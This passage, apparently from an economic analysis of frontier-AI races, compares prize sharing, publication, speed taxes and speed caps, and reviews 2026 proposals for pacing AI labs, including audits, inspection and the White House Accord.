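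A planner who counted both players' losses would wait for $112.5 billion. Giving the follower a small share of the prize barely raises the threshold, and even a quarter only doubles it. Sharing also doesn't make the players respond to the size of a catastrophe, which is still absent from the formula, so whoever sets the share has to allow for it. If each player would lose $1,000 billion, the right share would be about 49%.

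At exactly one half, neither player would ever deploy first, because the other would get the same money without paying the cost. The race would become a waiting game, as it does in Doraszelski's model when copying is free. Tan is willing to risk some excess delay because people can recover postponed gains but not a lost world. That argument is weaker if other dangers continue during the delay.

Companies could also shrink the prize for leading by publishing their discoveries. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, the labs advance together and none can get ahead. With three labs, one lab's extra research then brings every lab's finish forward by a third as much as it would have brought its own forward without publication. The lab therefore gets only a third of the benefit of finishing sooner, and it still bears a third of the added hazard. Because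 these shares are equal, it makes the same choice as the group would. The labs' average research share falls to 0.06%, the joint optimum. Awarding the prize by lottery would also remove the contest, but it would leave the average share at 0.33%.

Full and immediate publication is a lot to ask of labs. If they published three months late, a lab three months ahead of two equally advanced rivals would have nearly a 39% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. Labs might also keep their best work outside the arrangement. Gan considers neither foreign rivals, who could also read the published findings, nor people who might use them to do harm. Publishing safety findings has fewer of these drawbacks, but it doesn't remove the reward for being ahead in capability.

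All these schemes address only the racers' effects on one another, so none of them makes the racers count harm to anyone else. In the earlier patent race with one catastrophe for every ten successes, two firms that shared everything so completely that they acted as one would each choose an intensity of 0.048, whatever a catastrophe would cost outsiders. Suppose the invention is worth $250 million to society. If a catastrophe would cost outsiders $1,000 million, the best intensity is 0.063, so the firms would go too slowly. If it would cost them $2,000 million, the best intensity falls to 0.030 and the firms would go too fast. At $2,500 million, there should be no research at all.

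A government could in principle set Tan's share to account for harm to outsiders. If outsiders would lose $10,000 billion in a catastrophe, the players should wait until the prize reached about $2,600 billion, which would require a follower's share of 49.8%. But two players bargaining for themselves would have no reason to agree on that figure, so someone has to represent the outsiders, either in setting the share or by adding a tax for the harm to them.

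### Capping speed

If a government knew exactly what firms gained from speed, it could reach the same pace with a tax or a limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the government doesn't know this. Firms that are taxed still choose how fast to go, so if the government misjudges their gains, they will go faster or slower than it intended. A limit makes the speed certain but may prevent worthwhile progress.

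Suppose the government believes that at a speed of x, one more unit of speed is worth 100 − x million dollars to the firms. If that unit does steep damage to everyone else, 4x million dollars, the best policy seems to be either a tax of $80 million per unit or a cap at a speed of 20. If the damage is gentle, x/4 million dollars, the best policy seems to be either a tax of $20 million per unit or a cap at a speed of 80. Now suppose the firms actually gain $20 million more from each unit than the government thought.

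| | Steep damage | Gentle damage |
|---|---|---|
| Best speed | 24 | 96 |
| Speed under the tax | 40 | 100 |
| Speed under the cap | 20 | 80 |
| Loss from the tax ($ million) | 640 | 10 |
| Loss from the cap ($ million) | 40 | 160 |

When damage rises steeply with speed, the loss from the tax is sixteen times the loss from the cap, and when damage rises gently, the reverse is true. In simple cases like this one, the loss from the tax equals the loss from the cap multiplied by the square of the ratio of how fast the damage rises with speed to how fast the firms' gains fall.

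How steeply the damage from AI research rises depends on where the danger comes from. If every experiment carries the same small risk, each adds the same expected harm and a tax works well. If hurried researchers make more mistakes, or if systems become dangerous once they get ahead of what people know about safety, the damage rises quickly and a cap is safer.

Gan's main case is an extreme example of steep damage. Whatever pace the labs share, finishing a month before its rivals is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected stake. But the hazard that another month of delay would remove rises from 0.25% at the joint optimum to 8.3% at racing speed. A slightly wrong tax can therefore change the labs' pace a lot.

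Suppose the government charges the 2.7% of a lab's stake per month that his figures imply, but the market rewards a head start twice as strongly as the government assumed. The labs would slow only until another month of delay removed 7.75% of hazard, even if they didn't make the larger jumps in speed that a fixed charge might encourage. That is close to an untaxed race, with a chance of catastrophe still around 70%. If the market rewarded a head start half as strongly as assumed, the same charge would slow the labs well below the joint optimum. A cap at the joint optimum would be right in both cases, because the best common pace doesn't depend on how the labs divide the prize.

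A tax works better than a cap when the government understands the market but misjudges the danger, because the right charge does not depend on the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, labs that knew this would respond to the same charge by taking about 48 months, which is the joint optimum. A cap based on the 75% figure would make them take 69 months. That is 21 months of unnecessary delay, but the error under the tax in the earlier case would leave most of the danger in place, which is a good reason to prefer a cap when the catastrophe would be irreversible.

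A cap on research computing power would require inspectors to separate research from customer service, just as a tax would. Any cap on speed also needs a penalty, which is something like a tax, though nobody pays it if it works. At the joint optimum, a lab that secretly went faster would gain about 2.7% of its stake for each month it saved, or $21 billion in the earlier example. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to be at least $42 billion for each month saved.

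Inspection can make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan argues that it calms the early stages, because a player that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful, but that a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. He recommends combining inspection with a shared prize, so that coming second is not a disaster. Making the winner share its profits could also make a speed cap easier to enforce, because players would gain less by cheating.

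### Pacing proposals in 2026

Three prominent proposals from August and September 2026 address how AI companies should manage the danger of a race, and none relies on a tax on speed.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, comes closest to a cap. In the regime that Gan uses for his calibration, outside assessors estimate the risk that each company poses and the government limits it. The limit applies to risk instead of speed, so a company with good evidence of safety could go faster than one without it. Unlike a plain speed limit, this targets the harm directly and rewards safety work. But it depends on assessors being able to estimate a small chance of a disaster that has never happened, and on companies being candid with them.

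Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), the essay calls for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Neither promise limits speed, but coordination on pace could if companies agreed on a numerical limit and had reason to keep to it. In Gan's model, each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement at the joint optimum, and one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule.

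On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit or price on speed. Its text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later, but even then each company would choose its own pace.

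Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tests, labs lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by going faster. The accord would have the same weakness if its audits worked well, because a safer lab risks less by going faster.

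A limit agreed among the companies would also have to satisfy competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Gan notes that the accord's plan for regular meetings on safety standards may already raise antitrust concerns. The US Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of banning them, so an agreement on pace might survive if it were separate from prices and output. A government limit would give the companies firmer legal ground and also bind any that refused to sign.
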